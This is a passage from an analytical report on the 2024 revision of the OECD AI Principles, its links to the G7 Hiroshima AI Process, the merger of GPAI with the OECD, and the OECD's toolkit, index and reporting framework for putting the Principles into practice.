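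Principle 1.5 now also refers to responsible business conduct, under which companies work with their suppliers and users to address risks. The OECD suggested that the other parties involved might include hardware makers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. The Council narrowed "bias" to "harmful bias", meaning bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or reinforces stereotypes, and added labour rights and intellectual property rights to the list of risks. The Principles do not settle the disputes that generative AI had raised over unlicensed training data and who owns the results.

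The revision mentions environmental sustainability only briefly in Principle 1.1. The OECD interprets this more broadly than the wording requires, including support for energy-efficient AI designs, because training and running AI consume energy and water.

Recommendation 2.3 changed the most among those addressed to governments. Governments should now co-operate to make their governance "interoperable", meaning that different national rules should be compatible and able to handle common problems. They should also use outcome-based approaches, which set a goal and leave some freedom in how to reach it. The revision also added open-source tools and open science to 2.1, and social protection for displaced workers to 2.4.

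The Council also simplified the definition of an AI system's lifecycle, replacing a two-level scheme with a single list of phases from planning to retirement. The list includes adapting an existing model to a specific task, which suits companies that build products on someone else's model. The OECD considered the new definition clearer but the same in substance. The Council of Europe had already used the proposed version in its convention.

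### What governments said about advanced AI

The questionnaire gives a rough idea of what governments hoped for and feared, but few of the 46 Adherents at the time answered it. Seventeen respondents chose their top five opportunities from a prepared list, and only seven did the same for risks.

Productivity gains came first among the opportunities, closely followed by better healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. Cybersecurity threats and disinformation led the risks, ahead of bias and discrimination and of safety risks. The OECD wrote that "most Adherents" held these views on risks, which is misleading unless the reader finds the note below the chart showing that only seven governments responded. A majority could therefore be as few as four. The OECD did not identify the seven, so readers cannot tell whether they resembled the other Adherents.

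The report cites Adherents' priorities to support the clause on misinformation. If those priorities are taken from the questionnaire answers, the evidence is thin, although the G7 had separately expressed the same concern.

Governments generally spoke well of the Principles, but some doubted whether they were enough for frontier AI, the most capable general models. Some suggested assessing whether the Principles apply to such models. One government wanted more work on how well the Principles address frontier risks, and called for further standards and techniques for checking systems. Several thought regulation would also be necessary. Respondents also ranked aligning AI systems' objectives with human values among the important policy priorities.

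The revision addressed these doubts only in part. Principle 1.4(b) is relevant to frontier systems, but the Council created no separate category or stricter duties for them. The text is therefore general enough to cover every kind of AI, but it leaves the hardest cases to guidance and national law. Some governments had also stressed the need for regular reviews. Under the revised Recommendation, the next report is due by May 2029, and later ones at least every ten years. This is a slow timetable for AI, though the Council can act sooner, as it did when it updated the definition of an AI system in 2023.

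### The influence of the Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's government presented the revision as closely connected to the G7's work. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said the review took place "in alignment with the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process". In his speech at the ministerial meeting, printed in the Government of Japan's *Co-creation of the Flow of Change* (2024), Kishida promised to advance discussions by building on those outcomes.

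Some of the wording supports this. According to the summary of the Hiroshima guiding principles in Iida's June 2024 slides, one principle calls for public reports on the "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of advanced systems, and the revised Principle 1.3 includes the phrase "capabilities and limitations". Another Hiroshima principle covers watermarks and similar tools for identifying AI-generated content "where technically feasible", and the same phrase qualifies the revised Principles' clause on information integrity. The report to the Council also cites G7 priorities when it explains the changes on privacy and misinformation.

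However, these phrases are common in AI policy, and the OECD made the G7's fairly specific requests broader. The OECD asks for "meaningful information" where the G7 wanted public reporting, and it does not mention watermarks. The revised text has no direct counterpart to the Hiroshima principles on sharing information about incidents and protecting against insider threats. The revision also had influences besides the G7. The OECD credits the British summit for the idea behind 1.4(b) and its own expert group on risk and accountability for the thinking behind 1.5.

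The G7 also took ideas from the OECD. In the *AI Guiding Principles* (2023), the G7 told organisations to respect the rule of law, human rights, diversity and fairness, all of which were already in the OECD's 2019 text. The OECD and G7 commitments have stayed separate since the revision, and the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the Hiroshima reporting framework in June 2026.

### Iida's part in the revision

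Iida chaired both the G7 working group and the OECD committee, which makes him an obvious link between the two processes. The Secretariat also worked on both. Its staff analysed the G7 survey and then reused the questions, so similar wording could have reached the OECD text without any action by Iida.

No available document shows Iida proposing or defending a particular change. The report to the Council names no individual contributors. The account of the meeting by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications credits Kishida and Matsumoto but doesn't mention Iida, though he was one of the ministry's officials. Iida's slides are also impersonal, stating that many countries "welcomed productive synergy" between the Hiroshima process and the Principles.

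The Atlantic Council's *AI Connect II webinar* credits Iida with a "crucial role" in the OECD's foundational AI Principles. This may refer to Japan's early push for the subject or to his work in the G20, since there is no record of him taking part in the 2019 drafting. He did not mention the 2024 revision in the short history of AI governance that opened his Internet Governance Forum session in June 2025, according to the automatic captions of the IGF's *High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025).

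## The merger with GPAI and the work of applying the Principles

On 3–4 July 2024, two months after the Council revised the Principles, ministers meeting in New Delhi announced that GPAI and the OECD would combine their work on AI. France and Canada had announced GPAI in 2019. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Three years later it had 29 members, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023).

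GPAI brought policymakers and AI experts together to do research and run pilot projects. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Research centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo supported them. Iida's OECD committee, by contrast, prepares standards. The two bodies overlapped a good deal. GPAI's Secretariat was based at the OECD, its terms of reference copied the OECD's Principles word for word, and both bodies had expert groups on data.

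### Iida's post at GPAI

GPAI's biography of Iida lists him as co-chair of its Steering Committee but gives no dates. The post probably came with Japan's term as GPAI chair. According to *India to take over as chair of Global Partnership on AI* (2022), Japan held the co-chair's seat for 2022–2023 as the country leading GPAI's ministerial council. *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates that one-year term from November 2022. Iida therefore most likely served until late 2023, and India was chair when the members agreed to merge.

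GPAI was negotiating with the OECD over its Secretariat in 2023, so Iida would have held a post on each side, but no source records what he did in those talks.

### How the merger came about

The OECD hosted GPAI's Secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members negotiated a replacement during that year but failed to agree on one. GPAI's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), the concept note for the merger, gives no reason for the failure. The members extended the hosting by six months, to 30 June 2024, and a working group initially made up of 18 members looked for a lasting solution.

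In March the group said GPAI could either keep its structure and move its Secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council, where the members' representatives met between summits, chose the joint partnership the same day.

Settling the details took until the end of June. Members first asked for a clearer account of what the three expert centres would do. One member then secured clearer text on equal treatment and control of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting agreement ran out two days after that, so there was very little time to reopen the choice.

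The name still caused confusion. Five months later, GPAI's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration* (2024) confirmed that the name remained GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

### Members, money and decisions

The partnership began with 44 countries: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part but is not in that count. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, which brought the total to 46.

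India, Senegal and Serbia were not on the OECD's list of Adherents at the end of 2023. The concept note still allowed them to enter, because countries could either adhere to the Recommendation or accept the principles copied into GPAI's terms of reference. If that copy still had the 2019 wording, the three countries had not formally accepted the revised text when they entered, although their ministers did reaffirm a "collective commitment" to the Recommendation in the *2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration*. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, newcomers must adhere to the Recommendation itself, show that they promote responsible AI, and be able to nominate qualified experts.

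The main working body is the Plenary, which includes every member and meets at least twice a year. It sets the work programme, approves reports and admits new countries, always by consensus. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings but cannot make decisions. Ministers give general direction when they meet as the GPAI Council, which is separate from the OECD Council. Companies, trade unions, civil society and technical organisations attend as observers.

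"Equal footing" means the partnership must not distinguish between OECD members and other countries in its discussions, decisions or membership rules. The concept note also promised that nationals of every member could apply for Secretariat posts.

Most of the partnership's money comes from the OECD's core budget. Members that do not already contribute to that budget pay €20,000 a year, compared with €54,000 under the old arrangement. Canada, France and Japan continue to fund the expert centres in their own countries. Each centre has a seat on the Steering Group and may propose projects or run its own, but it needs the Plenary's approval to publish under the GPAI name. Work outside the agreed programme carries a related brand, and members have three weeks to comment before a centre uses that brand.

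### Did GPAI lose its independence?

The practical case for merging was strong because many countries belonged to both bodies and were supporting two secretariats and two expert networks on the same subject. The OECD (2024) also argued that the partnership would connect policy with research and bring in more developing and emerging economies.

GPAI's ministers promised in 2023 to strengthen its "unique and independent identity", but within months it was working under OECD rules with OECD staff. All but eight of its current members belong to the OECD. The Plenary approves the partnership's budget, but OECD members then adopt it as part of the OECD's budget. The concept note does not give the Plenary power to amend the Recommendation. India can block a GPAI report, but it has no seat on the OECD Council, which adopts changes to the Principles.

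GPAI had never been wholly separate from the OECD, however, which had housed its Secretariat from the start. Because decisions require consensus, Senegal has the same power to block one as the United States. A country outside the OECD has also co-chaired GPAI with an OECD member each year: India in 2024, Serbia in 2025 and Singapore in 2026. These arrangements protect countries outside the OECD, but it is easier to block a proposal than to get one written, and the Secretariat drafts most of the documents.

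The promised wider reach has mostly not happened so far. The New Delhi declaration particularly emphasized low- and middle-income countries, but the two countries that have joined since are both rich.

### What the partnership has done since

The three expert centres held a joint workshop in May 2025. According to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025), the workshop ended with a panel on GPAI's future that included a minister from Ghana, which is not a member. The expert community now has more than 500 people.

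Ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. The co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026) lists work on AI agents, new data on computing capacity and investment, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a study of AI in agriculture. The co-chairs also praise the merger as a success, but they were describing their own organisation. Their summary gives no example of a government that changed a policy because of these projects.

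### Why the Principles are hard to apply

When the OECD reviewed the Recommendation in 2024, governments mainly complained that the values-based Principles were too general to turn into practical measures. Some also lacked technical knowledge or money. They asked the OECD for detailed guidance, training, case studies and benchmarks, and several wanted technical standards and certification. Others suggested direct help with drafting policies.

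Iida raised the same problem in another session he moderated, at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* (2025), he called the Principles "very comprehensive and very high-level" and said that some people had asked how to make them practical. The OECD now has three tools relevant to that question.

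| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Toolkit, June 2026 | A government's answers about its AI policies | A list of gaps, with examples from other countries | Governments, especially in emerging economies |
| OECD.AI Index, February 2026 | 28 indicators for OECD members | A comparison of countries in five policy areas | Governments that want to track their progress |
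| Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | An organisation's answers about how it manages AI risks | A public report on the OECD's website | Companies and other organisations that develop, supply or use AI |

### The toolkit

The toolkit grew out of Costa Rica's experience with its own AI strategy, which it launched in October 2024. Marlon Avalos, an official at the country's science ministry, told the forum that his team had borrowed from OECD, UNESCO, European and American texts and still found it hard to move from principles to policy. He reasoned that if a stable and well-connected country had this trouble, others would too. Costa Rica chaired the OECD's 2025 ministerial meeting and proposed the toolkit there. Iida introduced the project at the forum, and Avalos and the OECD's Lucia Russo explained it. Nothing in the session suggests that Iida designed any of the toolkit, though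 Japan helped pay for it.

A ministry using the toolkit chooses one of six areas, such as data governance or skills, and marks each policy as absent, planned, in progress or in place. The first questions in the OECD (2026) worksheet are whether the country has a national AI strategy, whether the strategy assigns responsibilities and deadlines, and whether it has a multi-year budget. A country with a strategy but no budget would see the budget listed as a gap. It could then look at up to three examples from its own region or up to ten from around the world. It could also question a chatbot that answers from one chosen document and shows the source page beside its answer.

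The examples come mainly from the OECD's database of national policies, which held 2,297 initiatives when the OECD documented the system. Three language models screen each document for relevance, and OECD analysts check the doubtful cases. The OECD has not yet compared the models' results with a fixed set of human judgements.

An early draft followed the ten Principles, but officials could not tell where some policies belonged. Controlled testing of new AI products, for example, could have gone under either governance or the policy environment. Officials also said matching their plans to the Principles was fairly easy. They had more trouble finding out which policies were missing and how other countries had carried theirs out, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*.

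The six areas make the toolkit easier to use, but they correspond mostly to the Principles for governments. The complaint in 2024 was about the values-based Principles. An official who wants to know what fairness requires of a program that screens benefit claims might learn from the toolkit that the country has no oversight body, and find another country's law on the subject. The toolkit does not offer a way to test the program for discrimination, so the official would have to look for one in the OECD's separate catalogue of tools and metrics.

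Governments submit the examples, and the OECD does not check whether the policies worked, so a failed programme could appear beside a successful one. The first version also leaves out any policy for which the OECD has no relevant example, so a government cannot use the database to discover that it lacks one of those policies. The OECD plans to add factsheets on good practice and more examples from poorer countries, which would help with both problems.

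Some countries lack staff or infrastructure, which a questionnaire cannot supply. Avalos lost his connection during his talk, and Anne Rachel Ng, who heads Niger's information society agency, told the same forum that only about 22% of Africans had broadband.

The OECD held 14 interviews and four regional workshops while developing the toolkit, but it did not formally test the whole system before releasing it in June 2026. The best evidence so far is favorable comments from officials at a workshop in the spring, before the release. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* reported in November that Southeast Asian governments saw value in the toolkit and wanted help deciding what to do first. It is too early to judge the toolkit by the standard Costa Rica's minister set in the OECD (2026) post that introduced it, where she said she expected to see "concrete cases" of countries moving from principle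 to practice within a year.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD (2026) published its index on 19 February in response to governments that had asked for benchmarks. The index combines existing data from the AI Policy Observatory with new measures. A finance ministry could use it to see whether its country invests as much in research as its neighbours but trains fewer people.

The index measures both national AI capabilities and progress in carrying out the Recommendation. A rich country that already had strong universities and plenty of computing power before 2019 would do well on the capability measures even if it had ignored the Principles. Any combined score also depends on how much weight each indicator gets.

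The OECD's index also has narrow coverage. According to a summary of the index, it focuses on the five recommendations to governments, so it does little to show whether AI systems in a country are fair, transparent or safe. It compares only OECD members, which leaves out India, Senegal and most of the countries that the toolkit was meant to help. The index is currently a way to measure progress, and the OECD intends it to guide future monitoring. There is no evidence that it has caused any progress.

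### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct comes closest to the values-based Principles, because organisations use it to report what they do about risk, security and transparency. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 and presented it again at its ministerial meeting on 2 June. Model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI now answer different questions, and the form is simpler for small companies.

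Participation has grown: the OECD lists 25 reports published in 2025 and 35 in 2026 up to 19 November, including new ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten of the 19 newcomers in 2026 are French, probably partly because of France's G7 presidency and the launch in Paris. Nine organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again, though the rules call for annual reports. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, and 21 of them had a report online by 19 November. Mistral AI and Capgemini were among those that did not.

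From the first 20 reports, the OECD (2025) concluded that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to find and reduce risks, such as attacking their own models to expose weaknesses. Participants also said that the reporting exercise improved co-ordination inside their organisations, according to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce's chief ethics officer argued that a common format helps companies that face different rules in different countries.

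All of this evidence comes from the participants. The OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not verify the answers. It can remove an organisation whose conduct contradicts its report, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. However, it would usually need a journalist, researcher or employee to discover the contradiction first.

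Outside assessments are mixed. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, found that reporting was useful to companies and that the flexible format let many kinds of organisation take part. But according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), reviewers of the first round found the answers too general and uneven in scope to compare or verify easily.

Version 2.0 improves on this but still does not ask organisations which risks they face or which risk each safeguard addresses. A company that sells an AI agent with access to customers' bank accounts could describe its testing procedure and risk committee at length without mentioning that the agent might send money to a fraudster. *Unmitigated?* recommends that frameworks require companies to link each safeguard to a risk, which would also make reports easier to compare from year to year. The OECD's next analysis will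 cover the reports it received by 1 September 2026.
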